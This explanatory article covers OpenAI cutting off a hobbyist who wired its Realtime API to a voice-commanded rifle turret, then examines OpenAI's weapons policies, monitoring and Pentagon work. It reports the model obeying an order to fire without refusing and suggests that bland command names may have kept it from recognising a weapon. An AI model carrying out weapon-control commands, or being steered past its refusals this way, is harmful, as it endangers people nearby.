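# OpenAI's cut-off of the engineer behind a ChatGPT-controlled rifle turret (January 2025)

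## The rifle, the videos and the cut-off

In January 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, cut off an engineer who had connected its technology to a motorised rifle. The engineer, a hobbyist known online as STS 3D, had posted short videos in which he gave an order aloud and the rifle swung round and fired. The videos spread on social media, and when a journalist asked OpenAI about them, the company replied that the engineer had broken its usage policies, which bar customers from using its services to develop or use weapons.

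The device was a turret, a motorised mount that turns, aims and fires the gun fixed to it. Press reports also call it a sentry gun or a robotic rifle. It was one man's project, and in the footage it appeared to fire only blanks. People still argued about the cut-off, partly because OpenAI had announced a partnership with Anduril, a maker of AI-powered drones and missiles, the month before. Some thought the company had enforced a sensible rule, while others called it hypocritical or doubted that the cut-off would stop anybody, since plenty of other AI models were available.

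### From a desk chair to a rifle

The engineer built the turret after many other workshop projects. The list of YouTube uploads accompanying STS 3D's video *Here's a quick update on Sentradel, the new company I’m starting* gives their order but not their dates. Early entries cover 3D printing, distance sensors and a robot arm. Two are about connecting ChatGPT to Fusion 360, a program for designing mechanical parts, so the rifle was not his first experiment with the chatbot.

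Next he posted a "new desk chair design", tagged as both robotics and furniture. He called the next upload part 2 of "the project build" and the one after it part 3, so the chair was probably part 1. If so, the machine began as a moving seat, which would help explain why it could later carry a man's weight. Later he posted a simulation of aiming and firing with a laser, a clip about recoil and an update on a tracking system. He then posted a demonstration of an "LLM based control interface". (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) He had apparently worked on aiming, firing and tracking before he showed a language model controlling any of them.

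He also posted the work on TikTok. Toole reproduced the caption, "OpenAI Realtime API project integration", in *ChatGPT Shuts Down Viral Voice-Activated Sentry Gun Powered By Its A.I*. By 7 January 2025 the clip had reached X, and a Reddit user posted it under the title "OpenAI realtime API connected to a rifle".

Victor Tangermann, editor at the technology news site Futurism, described the clips in *Engineer Creates OpenAI-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle, Rides It Like Mechanical Bull* and asked OpenAI and the engineer for comment. Only OpenAI replied. His second article, *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*, reported the cut-off. It was out by the evening of 9 January, because Slashdot (2025) quoted it that day under the same headline, and the first reader comment there is timed at 7.22 pm. The news that OpenAI had acted therefore came about two days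 after the clip appeared on X.

### What the clips showed

In the best-known clip, STS 3D stands beside a rifle mounted on a machine that Tangermann compared in size to a washing machine. "ChatGPT, we're under attack from the front left and front right," he says in an offhand tone, and tells it to respond accordingly. The rifle turns at once to one side and then the other, firing towards the nearby walls. A cheerful synthetic voice then says, "If you need any further assistance, just let me know." Much of the unease in the coverage came from that line, which sounds like routine customer service.

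According to ZME Science, another part of the footage shows him astride the mount while it swivels under him like a mechanical bull. The scene reminded both ZME Science and Tangermann of the officer who rides a nuclear bomb in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. The ride was a joke, and it is weak evidence of what the AI could do, since neither account describes a spoken command that set the machine moving.

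A third clip shows more of the turret's abilities, because the turret had to find a target by itself, which the first clip did not require. LatestLY reported that the engineer says "ChatGPT, begin color tracking on the color black", and the gun fires at black balloons. LatestLY took the clip from an X post of 16 January, a week after the news of the cut-off. Someone else had shared his video in that post, so its date doesn't establish when he filmed it or that he was still using OpenAI's services in mid-January.

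Tangermann wrote that the rifle fired "what appeared to be blanks", cartridges that make the noise and flash of a shot without sending out a bullet. ZME Science called them blanks without qualification. The picture caption on Tangermann's second article describes a rifle that can "fire bullets". The gun may well have been capable of that, but none of these accounts describes a live round in the videos, or an injury. The other firing listed in STS 3D's uploads is the laser simulation.

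The use of blanks also weakens several outlets' claim that the rifle was accurate. Tangermann wrote of its "terrifying speeds and accuracy", and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* likewise described both as impressive. The speed is visible in the videos, but blanks leave no holes from which to measure accuracy, and the man had asked only for fire in two rough directions.

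### How speech became movement

An application programming interface (API) linked the voice to the gun. An AI company's API is a paid connection through which a developer's software sends requests to a model running on the company's computers and gets answers back. STS 3D wrote in his caption that he used the Realtime API, which OpenAI built for live spoken conversation inside other people's products.

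Developers normally use a feature called function calling to let a language model operate hardware such as a motor. The developer gives the model a list of actions that the surrounding software can perform, with a description of each. For a lamp, the list might contain one action, "set brightness", which takes a number from 0 to 100. When the user says the room is gloomy, the model can respond with a structured command to set brightness to 80, either instead of an ordinary sentence or alongside one. Only the developer's program is connected to the lamp. It reads the command, determines whether to carry it out and, if so, passes it to the electronics.

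Any voice-controlled machine can work the same way. A microphone picks up the speech, and the developer's program sends the sound to the model through the API. The model returns a command and perhaps a spoken reply. The program passes the command to a motor controller, the circuit that turns instructions into motion. The model needs only a description of the available commands to turn a phrase such as "turn left" into machine-readable form, which is a large part of why a hobbyist could attempt the project. Gizmodo supposed that ChatGPT would need "some simple training" for this step, but training in the usual sense, which alters the model itself, is unnecessary.

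STS 3D's turret probably worked in exactly this way, but that is an inference. Tangermann wrote that it was "still unclear how exactly" the engineer had built OpenAI's technology into the project. The footage shows that the system received a spoken sentence, that the rifle moved and fired, and that a synthetic voice answered. The caption names the API but does not mention function calling, and the engineer gave reporters no explanation.

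The largest unknown is how much the model decided. His order in the first clip doesn't include an angle, a number of shots or the word "fire". The model may have worked out from "under attack" that it should shoot, and chosen where and how often. Or STS 3D may have prepared a few set movements, and the model only matched his sentence to one of them. Both would look the same on video. One Slashdot reader asked what part of this was AI, beyond understanding "left" and "right".

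That reader had a point about perception, at least. The first clip contains no attackers. The rifle fired at walls because a man had said that the threat lay to the left and right, and nothing in the published descriptions suggests that the model was processing images of the room. The turret did need some way of seeing in the balloon clip, but tracking a patch of colour is a standard hobby robotics exercise that requires no language model. STS 3D had also posted his tracking update before the language-model demonstration, so ChatGPT most likely only switched on a tracker that he had already made. A person gave the order to begin in both clips, which bears on whether the turret counts as an autonomous weapon.

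Every exchange with the model ran through OpenAI's computers, so the company could cut off the engineer's access. It had no control over the mount, the motors or the rifle.

### What OpenAI said

OpenAI's known comment on the case came from a spokesperson, who told Futurism that the company had "proactively identified" the breach of its policies and had told the engineer to stop before Futurism's inquiry arrived. The spokesperson added that OpenAI's usage policies forbid customers to use its services to make or operate weapons or "to automate certain systems that can affect personal safety".

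In the statement as Futurism quoted it, OpenAI describes a finding and an instruction to stop, but does not say that it closed an account. Tangermann reported the cut-off in his own words, writing that the company "responded by saying it had cut off STS 3D's access". There is no particular reason to doubt his paraphrase, since he had dealt with OpenAI directly and the company is not known to have disputed the report, but later outlets described the cut-off differently. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks developer who linked ChatGPT to weapons system* specified that OpenAI had revoked the engineer's API access. Toole wrote that he had lost access to ChatGPT, which is a separate product. Dev.ua's *Engineer creates Terminator-style robotic rifle based on ChatGPT* reported that the company had blocked him from its services in general. The Decoder's version fits the technology best, since the turret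 depended on the API. Toole and dev.ua, like Gizmodo, credited Futurism for the news, so their agreement that a cut-off took place adds little to the original report.

OpenAI used the word "proactively" to claim that it had acted before a journalist wrote to it. It did not claim to have acted before the video went viral, and it gave no date for either the discovery or the notice. A commenter on Slashdot concluded that the company had acted only after wide publicity, and suspected that anyone doing the same in secret could carry on. The two-day interval is consistent with that reading, but equally consistent with OpenAI having spotted the turret earlier in its own records of API use. Gizmodo wrote that OpenAI "had viewed the video", which would settle the question, but that claim does not appear in the statement as Futurism quoted it.

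STS 3D was an OpenAI customer, not an employee. OpenAI called him "the developer", meaning someone who builds on its services, and Tangermann described him as an individual user with no apparent ties to the military or to defence contractors. The headline "OpenAI cuts off engineer" could be misread to mean that the company had dismissed a member of its own staff. The Italian site iCrewPlay made that misreading easier by reporting that OpenAI had swiftly ended "ogni rapporto" (every relationship) with the engineer.

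### What he did next

That description remained accurate for about seven months. STS 3D did not reply to Futurism for either article, and the coverage contains no comment from him on OpenAI's decision. He kept posting. On the YouTube list, the next entry after the language-model demonstration is an update to his ChatGPT add-in for Fusion 360, followed by three clips about a dishwasher. If he made the add-in clip after the cut-off, he must have kept or regained some access to ChatGPT, or else filmed older work. The list has no dates that would show when he made it.

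On 11 August 2025 he wrote on X that he was starting a company named Sentradel. *Detect, Track, Neutralize*, an article on defences against small drones, reproduced the post. According to dev.ua's *American startup Sentradel showed autonomous turrets for destroying FPV drones*, the company's turret uses machine vision and listening devices to detect small attack drones, and then shoots them down. The founders argue that a $500 drone can destroy a $10 million tank, and that armies cannot afford to answer each drone with a $100,000 missile.

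In June 2026, Deep Tech Week's *Sentradel* listed the company's systems as in development and its pre-orders as dependent on regulatory and export approvals. Buyers would be able to choose between a fully autonomous mode and one that keeps a person in the loop. Neither dev.ua nor Deep Tech Week mentions voice control or any OpenAI model.

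## The case that OpenAI was right to cut him off

The simplest defence of the cut-off is that OpenAI's rules forbade customers to develop or use weapons with its services, and STS 3D had used one of those services to fire a rifle. The rule had been public for a year and made no exception for hobbyists or blanks.

The defence goes beyond the wording. Each order that STS 3D spoke went to OpenAI's computers, which sent back the answer. Unlike a shop that sells a hammer, the company therefore took a small part every time the rifle fired on his word, and a supplier can reasonably decline to do that whether or not anybody gets hurt. The engineer also lost fairly little, since he kept the mount, the motors and the gun.

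### The rule in January 2025

The usage policy in force at the time of the cut-off dated from 10 January 2024. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) lists no revision after that until 29 January 2025, about three weeks after the cut-off, and describes that one as a clarification of prohibitions under applicable laws. The 2024 version had four rules for all OpenAI services, which WiredWhite AI's website reproduces. The second is "Don't use our service to harm yourself or others", and its examples include "develop or use weapons, injure others or destroy property". The Independent quoted the phrase about weapons when the rule was new, and another firm, Lunar AI (2024), copied almost the same text into its own policy under the same date.

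The rule's list of examples counts against the argument that perhaps the engineer broke no rule if nobody came to harm. That argument treats the rule as being about harm, with weapons only as an example. But "injure others" is a separate example, and the two would largely overlap if using a weapon broke the rule only when somebody got hurt.

The phrase "use weapons" is broad enough that, read literally, it might cover a hunter who asks ChatGPT how to adjust a rifle sight, and OpenAI has to use some judgement in cases like that. But it clearly covers a rifle that fires when its owner speaks to the model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix said in January 2024 that the rule also applied to armed forces, even as the company dropped a separate ban on military use.

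In its statement on the turret, OpenAI also justified the cut-off by saying that customers may not "automate certain systems that can affect personal safety". That phrase is not in the four universal rules. Bai (2024) explained in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* that the 2024 version also had separate lists for developers using the API and for the GPT Store, OpenAI's shop for customised chatbots. The spokesperson was probably paraphrasing an item on the API list about automated decisions. The closest wording in the October 2025 version bans "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review", and those areas include law enforcement, critical infrastructure and the safety components of products.

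This is the weaker of the two grounds. Hobby weapons are not among the areas in the later list, and STS 3D was present and gave the orders himself. Whether that amounts to human review depends on how much the model decided. If the movements were prepared in advance, he had already reviewed what the gun would do, but if the model chose where to shoot, nobody checked its choice before the rifle fired. OpenAI didn't need to settle this, because the ban on weapons was enough.

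### Later rules

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced "develop or use weapons" with "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE". (CBRNE stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive.) The ban was previously an example of harm and is now a separate item, so the lawyer's point no longer applies. The word "conventional" also makes clear that an ordinary rifle counts.

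OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November 2026, has the same weapons clause, but its rule on human review now applies to high-stakes "actions", explicitly including decisions, transactions and other steps that materially affect a person's safety or rights. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) calls this a clarification, but the new wording fits machinery better than the old, since a motor that moves at a model's command is more obviously carrying out an action than making a decision. The list of sensitive areas now begins with "such as", which leaves room for others.

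Both the 2025 and 2026 versions let customers appeal a penalty they think is mistaken, which makes the process fairer because OpenAI writes the rules, judges breaches and enforces the penalties. STS 3D is not known to have appealed. Both versions also let OpenAI withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its users "or anyone else", so it could act against a similar turret today even if the weapons clause did not cover it.

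Anthropic, the competitor that makes Claude, has set out more detailed rules for machines. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced controls, effective 12 November, on physical actions that Claude takes autonomously. According to Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the controls apply when hardware acts on the model's output without human approval and could hurt somebody, for instance by driving where people may be present or by striking a person nearby. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time. The machine must also stop, or hold a safe state, if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. Any limits on speed, force or reach must be built into the equipment or a controller that works independently of the model, so that a bad answer from Claude cannot override them.

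These rules would treat STS 3D's mount and his gun differently. Anthropic would apparently let a customer use Claude to drive the swivelling mount that he rode, as long as somebody could stop it and its speed was capped. Once he bolted a rifle to it, an emergency stop would not make it acceptable, because Anthropic separately bans software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" and its ban on building weapons explicitly covers retrofitted hardware. The company had practical reasons to be specific. It had found several attempts to develop weapon guidance or control software with Claude, according to a report by The Verge that the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed in *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026).

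Anthropic's rules are some evidence that OpenAI's decision was an ordinary one for a supplier, though they came almost two years after the cut-off and never bound OpenAI.

### How OpenAI enforces its rules

Nobody at OpenAI had to approve the turret in advance. The company used to review developers' applications, but according to its changelog, it stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022 and dropped the requirement to register applications two weeks later. It would rely instead on "a combination of automated and manual methods to monitor for policy violations". This meant a developer could connect a model to almost anything, and OpenAI would find out only afterwards, if at all.

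Since then, the first safeguard has been the model itself. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes training ChatGPT to refuse instructions or plans that could enable violence. The next is monitoring, which OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) lists as the stage after a model's release. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), drawing on the April post, reports that software flags suspicious use and trained staff then read the flagged material in context. Finally, the company can act against the account. Anthropic's list of sanctions gives an idea of the range, from warning a customer and slowing or limiting their use to suspending them or ending their access.

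These safeguards draw on different evidence. The model can use only the current conversation, while monitoring software can compare many requests from one account, and a member of staff can watch a video on X. OpenAI's descriptions of these safeguards all date from after the cut-off and mostly concern typed conversations in ChatGPT, so they are only a rough guide to how it monitored spoken API traffic in January 2025.

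### Why the model did not refuse

One critic thought the real scandal was that the first safeguard, ChatGPT's own ability to refuse, had failed. A commenter called Stevvo wrote in *Hobbyist Builds AI-Assisted Rifle Robot Using ChatGPT*, a thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, that one might expect a language model to refuse to give targeting commands to a rifle's motors. Instead, "It complies happily", although it turns down everyday conversation about politics. If OpenAI's own product accepted the order, it seems odd to penalise the customer for giving it.

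The model may not have had the information it needed to refuse. If STS 3D used function calling, he chose how to describe the available commands to the model. If he named them "turn" and "activate", a sentence about being under attack could easily have come from a game. He may equally have described the rifle plainly, in which case the training failed outright. He hasn't published that part of his program, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

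In either case, the lack of a refusal did not give him permission. Under Anthropic's policy, a customer who runs into an automatic block has not necessarily broken a rule, and by the same reasoning, one who meets no block has not necessarily followed the rules. OpenAI could still cut him off afterwards, just as a bank that fails to stop a fraudulent payment can still close the account.

Stevvo's objection still undermines any suggestion that the case showed OpenAI's safeguards working well, though it doesn't undermine the decision to cut off STS 3D. The company relied on noticing the turret after it had fired, which would be too late if another customer loaded live ammunition and aimed at somebody.

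### What "proactively" covers

OpenAI's claim to have acted "proactively" means only that it acted before Futurism's inquiry. Its staff may still have learned of the turret from social media. The Hacker News commenter metacritic12 assumed so, describing the cut-off as a targeted ban "probably because this video got traction".

Even if that is what happened, OpenAI would still have been enforcing a real rule against a real breach, and it is hard to see why evidence from a public video should count for less than evidence from its own records. OpenAI's later policies invite people to report misuse, so the company does not claim to find every breach itself. It also makes sense to act on famous cases first because other people may copy them. Another commenter, swatcoder, thought that OpenAI wanted to keep such uses from being "normalized or presumed", a much more modest goal than eliminating them.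 Swatcoder suspected the company of wanting to impress politicians and protect its own defence business, but the risk of copying is a reason to act whether or not OpenAI had those motives.

If publicity was the trigger, OpenAI cannot cite the case as proof that its monitoring works. It would have caught a man who filmed himself and named OpenAI's product in the caption. Someone who builds a similar device and tells nobody would have much less to fear. Only the undisclosed dates of OpenAI's notice to STS 3D and of its systems' first flag on his account (if there was one) could show whether publicity was the trigger.

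### Whether a harmless stunt deserved it

The case for leniency is easy to sympathise with. On Hacker News, martythemaniak dismissed the affair as a publicity stunt by the engineer and public relations by OpenAI, and kristjansson called the ChatGPT part "a bit of a lark for views". STS 3D was apparently firing only blanks, and was showing off a clever machine to people who enjoy them.

But OpenAI had no way to check what was in the rifle. The exchange with the API would have been the same with live rounds in the magazine. If the company allowed blanks and banned bullets, it would have to take each customer's word for which they were using. Hot gas from the muzzle can also injure people at close range when a blank is fired, and speech recognition makes mistakes. Under the rule as written, OpenAI doesn't have to judge how careful each amateur is.

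STS 3D later started Sentradel, an anti-drone turret company, which makes it harder to maintain that his rifle turret was only ever a joke. OpenAI could not have known this in January, so it can't justify the decision to cut him off.

A better complaint is that the penalty was too harsh. OpenAI told the engineer to stop, and a warning alone might have been enough for a man who had hurt nobody and hidden nothing. It is unknown whether he ignored the notice or lost access as soon as he received it. Few people would call the cut-off harsh if he ignored the notice. If OpenAI gave him no chance to comply, it was strict but still within its rules.

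### How often OpenAI enforces the weapons rule

There is no known public count of customers who have lost access under the weapons rule, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it treated STS 3D as it treats others. The closest figure comes from the company's announcement of 30 October 2026 on preventing violence, which said that OpenAI had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) noted that the company gave no number for accounts banned or paused, and Rijo pointed out that it offered no earlier quarter for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests. One case that OpenAI cited was very different from that of a hobbyist with a motorised mount. The company passed information to the FBI about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. The farmer's lawyer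 denies his guilt.

The new measures in the announcement would probably not have caught the turret either. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will give teenagers less practical information about weapons and will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence. OpenAI may pause the account if that happens several times. STS 3D was a developer using the API, and he gave his order casually and showed no sign of wanting to hurt a real person.

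OpenAI has promised more information in a Community Safety Report, to be published every six months from early 2027. The first edition will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, it will explain how the company trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and similar problems, with anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data". OpenAI has not promised to include the number of accounts it bans, and it has not said whether it will separate weapons cases from other threats of violence, or API customers from ChatGPT users. Without those figures, readers still won't be able to tell whether the rule regularly stops people or mainly catches those whose videos go viral.

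## The charge that OpenAI refuses hobbyists what it offers armed forces

OpenAI cut off STS 3D about a month after agreeing to work with a weapons maker, and some of the coverage compared the two decisions. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had military contracts but strictly forbade using tools like ChatGPT for weapons. Tangermann wrote that OpenAI had deleted its ban on military use the year before, while the engineer, as a private individual, seemed to be "out of luck". He suggested that an OpenAI model in a military gun "could be right around the corner".

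Critics charge that OpenAI cares more about who directs a weapon than about the weapon itself. In January 2025 this was largely a prediction, since OpenAI was not known to supply a model for anything resembling the turret. The charge is better supported now that OpenAI has signed larger defence contracts, adopted principles that allow some targeting work and reserved the right to exempt approved partners from its rules. OpenAI does have a respectable reason for treating an army differently from a hobbyist, but that reason depends on safeguards that outsiders mostly cannot inspect.

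### The ban that OpenAI deleted

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) first reported that a rewrite of the page had removed the military example. OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, said the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He declined to say whether the remaining ban on harm covered all military use.

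After the deletion, the weapons ban still applied to both armed forces and hobbyists, so an army that connected ChatGPT to a rifle would have broken the same rule as STS 3D. The deletion allowed military work that OpenAI did not count as weapons work.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University and a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told The Intercept that the new wording would let OpenAI support military operations as long as it defined weapons development narrowly. She thought it would be "disingenuous" to contribute to warfighting platforms while denying any involvement in weapons, because a weapon is part of a larger system that includes the means of commanding it.

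OpenAI's response to the turret supports her. ChatGPT probably only turned speech into commands, but OpenAI still counted that as using its service for a weapon. If that standard is right for a hobbyist, it is hard to see why it should not also apply to armed forces that use software to pass orders to armed machines.

### Anduril and the limit to drones

OpenAI and Anduril announced their partnership on 4 December 2024. According to ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), they would work on systems that protect American and allied personnel from drones, so that those systems could "detect, assess and respond to" dangerous aircraft in real time. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) added that the project would train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations.

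The limit to drones matters because destroying an unmanned aircraft before it hits a barracks is morally different from shooting at people, and is about the easiest use of a weapon to defend. But Axios described anti-drone work as the "initial focus", which left room for other uses, and "respond" could mean anything from sounding an alarm to opening fire. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) reported that OpenAI's technology would go into the weapons maker's own systems.

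Anduril also works on fire control for air defence, the equipment that directs shots at a target. In October 2025 it won a US Army competition for fire control against drones, as Ames (2025) reported in *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*. OpenAI is not known to have a part in that system.

### Bullfrog, the military gun turret

In his article on the cut-off, Tangermann also pointed to an American defence contractor that had shown off an AI-enabled machine gun in 2024. He did not name the contractor, but the description fits Allen Control Systems, a Texas company that makes a gun called Bullfrog. DroneLife's *Bullfrog™ System Showcases Advanced Autonomous Capabilities at Department of Defense Technology Event* describes a demonstration in Indiana in August 2024. Bullfrog is a standard M240 machine gun fitted with cameras and software,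 and it can find, track and destroy a drone within seconds.

Accounts differ on what its operator does. In Fortune, Mathews (2025) described software that identifies and aims at a drone "so a human can shoot". Janes, the defence publisher, calls the system fully autonomous with a human "on the loop", which usually means that someone supervises and can intervene but need not approve each shot. The two accounts may describe different settings.

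The US military has since bought Bullfrog. Defense One's *SOCOM to get robotic anti-drone turret for maritime platforms* (2025) reported a contract to put it on boats and other vehicles for special operations forces, and Janes reported a Marine Corps award in July 2026. In tests, Bullfrog shot down drones but its gun also jammed, according to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapon Tested by U.S. Military* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents.

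Bullfrog is not known to use any OpenAI model. NextGen Defense attributes its abilities to computer vision and proprietary control software. The comparison therefore shows that the American military buys guns that aim themselves, but not that OpenAI applies a double standard. Evidence for that would have to come from OpenAI's own contracts.

### The Pentagon contracts

*Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported in July 2025 that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI would develop AI for national security missions. The Intercept later sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) found that each contract was worth up to $200 million and that the prototypes ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Sophia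 Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told Biddle that engineers were working with the military on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Her remark covered the AI companies together, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI has built a targeting system.

OpenAI went further in February 2026, when it agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, promises that nobody will use the company's technology to "direct autonomous weapons systems". The published contract clause is narrower. It allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", and forbids letting the system independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Where none of them does, the clause does not forbid it.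 The next sentence requires testing before the military uses AI in autonomous systems, which would be pointless if policy banned those systems altogether.

This supports an objection that Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, made in 2024. She told The Intercept that OpenAI's rewritten policy put legality ahead of safety, although much weapons work is legal. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* raised a similar doubt about OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise of "human responsibility" for the use of force. The phrase could mean that someone answers for an attack afterwards without having approved it.

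OpenAI says the wording is only one safeguard. It keeps control of its own safety filters, and security-cleared staff stay involved. It also supplies the models only through the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself.

The turret makes OpenAI's argument about the cloud less reassuring, because the rifle fired on orders that STS 3D sent through OpenAI's computers. He was there giving the orders, so the turret was not a fully autonomous weapon, but it showed that a remote model can help operate a gun while the connection holds. OpenAI's argument is stronger in a war, when an enemy may jam the signal. Running the model in the cloud also lets OpenAI cut off access, as it did with STS 3D.

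### The principles on the use of force

OpenAI published its fullest statement on military work, the Principles for National Security Partnerships, on 8 July 2026. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) confirms that the principles also cover the company's existing work for the Pentagon. Under the principles, OpenAI will not support systems that remove "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force. Such judgement does not require "a human decision on every discrete system action", but people must make informed decisions beforehand about the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints.

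Targeting work is therefore possible, with closer scrutiny for systems that automate much of the process. OpenAI also declines to draw a fixed line between offence and defence, because the same operation can be either depending on its purpose and context. That is a reasonable point about military practice, but it means the defensive purpose stressed in the Anduril announcement does not limit OpenAI's work in general.

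An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A system that does this within preset limits seems to fit that definition, and the principles seem to allow it. Yet Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in late November that OpenAI still promises its technology will not direct autonomous weapons for the Pentagon. The Pentagon contract may simply be stricter than the principles, or OpenAI may be using "autonomous weapon" in a narrower sense. OpenAI describes the promise and the principles as consistent but does not say which explanation applies.

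By this standard, STS 3D supervised his rifle fairly closely, at least if the model did not choose the shots. He gave an order before it fired, whereas the principles could allow an officer to set limits and leave individual shots to the machine. The clearest difference is that nobody had approved his project.

### Exceptions for approved partners

The version of OpenAI's usage policies in force since 20 November 2026 bans national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses "without our review and approval". The 2025 version already required review and approval for national security and intelligence uses, but not for law enforcement.

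OpenAI may also grant "specific partners" exceptions to "certain restrictions" in the policies. It considers the partner's identity, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments on compliance. An exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. Military customers must still preserve human judgement over the use of force. OpenAI does not list the restrictions it may lift, so an exception to the weapons ban seems possible.

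OpenAI now says openly that some partners get different terms, so it is no longer announcing one rule for everybody while quietly excusing the army, which would be hypocritical. Critics can still ask whether the difference is fair, and they can point out that the explicit exceptions came almost two years after the cut-off. When OpenAI acted against STS 3D, its last known public explanation of the weapons rule was Felix's, that it applied to armed forces too.

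### Voice commands for drone swarms

The closest known parallel to the turret in OpenAI's military work is a $100 million Pentagon contest. The official announcement, the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), asked for software that turns a commander's "voice, text, and haptic [touch] input into machine execution". A month later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that two companies chosen to compete had partnered with OpenAI. A later Bloomberg report, carried by ThePrint, identified one as Applied Intuition, a contractor that makes autonomous vehicles.

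The contest is official, but Bloomberg's account of OpenAI's role relies on unnamed sources. Because several people gave the same account, it is fairly strong evidence that companies entered bids involving OpenAI's technology. It describes planned work and does not show that a swarm has flown on orders translated by an OpenAI model.

The model's job in the planned drone system would be almost the same as in the turret. A battlefield commander would speak the commands, as STS 3D did, and according to Bloomberg, OpenAI's technology would only translate them into digital instructions for the drones. It most likely translated commands for the rifle in the same way.

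The turret and the drone swarm differ in who authorises fire. STS 3D gave the order himself, and the turret is not known to have needed any separate approval to shoot. Bloomberg's sources said OpenAI's technology would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or deciding on targets. Somebody or something else would have to authorise an attack, though the reports do not identify who or what. If that separation works, a mistranslated order could send drones to the wrong place without releasing a weapon.

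Even so, by the standard OpenAI applied to STS 3D, translating orders for armed drones would be weapons use. The limits make the military system safer, but the model remains in the chain of command. Defence officials were also concerned and, according to The Decoder, stressed that generative AI should translate commands and not control the drones' behaviour. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) revealed that Google left the contest after an internal ethics review, though the company officially gave another explanation, so a company could evidently hold a Pentagon contract and still turn this work down.

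### OpenAI's answer, and who can check it

OpenAI is not known to have publicly compared STS 3D with its military customers, but its documents suggest how it would answer the charge. The principles leave decisions about force to governments that are accountable to their publics and respect the rule of law. A soldier acts under the laws of war and a chain of command, and can be punished for disobeying either. OpenAI can review a military's proposed use, write limits into the contract and end it if the military breaks them. STS 3D had to obey the law, but he had no commander or approved plan, and the public knew him only by a handle.

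This answers the simple charge of inconsistency well. Most countries let soldiers use weapons that private citizens may not own, and few people find that hypocritical. It is less clear why OpenAI should refuse hobbyists outright, since it could in theory review their projects too. It probably does so because inspecting one amateur's workshop would take a lot of work and bring in very little revenue.

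The public cannot tell how well the military safeguards work. OpenAI has published only extracts from the classified-network contract. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, said that only releasing the whole contract would clarify the matter. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, had written that she was not "obligated to share contract language". The Intercept has a conflict of interest because it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but that does not change the fact that the full contract is unpublished.

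A dispute in September 2026 showed how little outsiders can establish. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that one of the released documents included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the clause and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the released papers was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then said within hours to disregard that confirmation while the Pentagon investigated. OpenAI may well be right, since agencies can release the wrong file, but even the government's lawyer could not immediately say which text was in force.

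The clause matters because refusal is one of OpenAI's safeguards, and the turret fired partly because the model did not refuse. OpenAI said in February that its cloud arrangement would let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respected OpenAI's limits, but in the July principles it accepts that how much it can see of highly sensitive work "may appropriately be limited".

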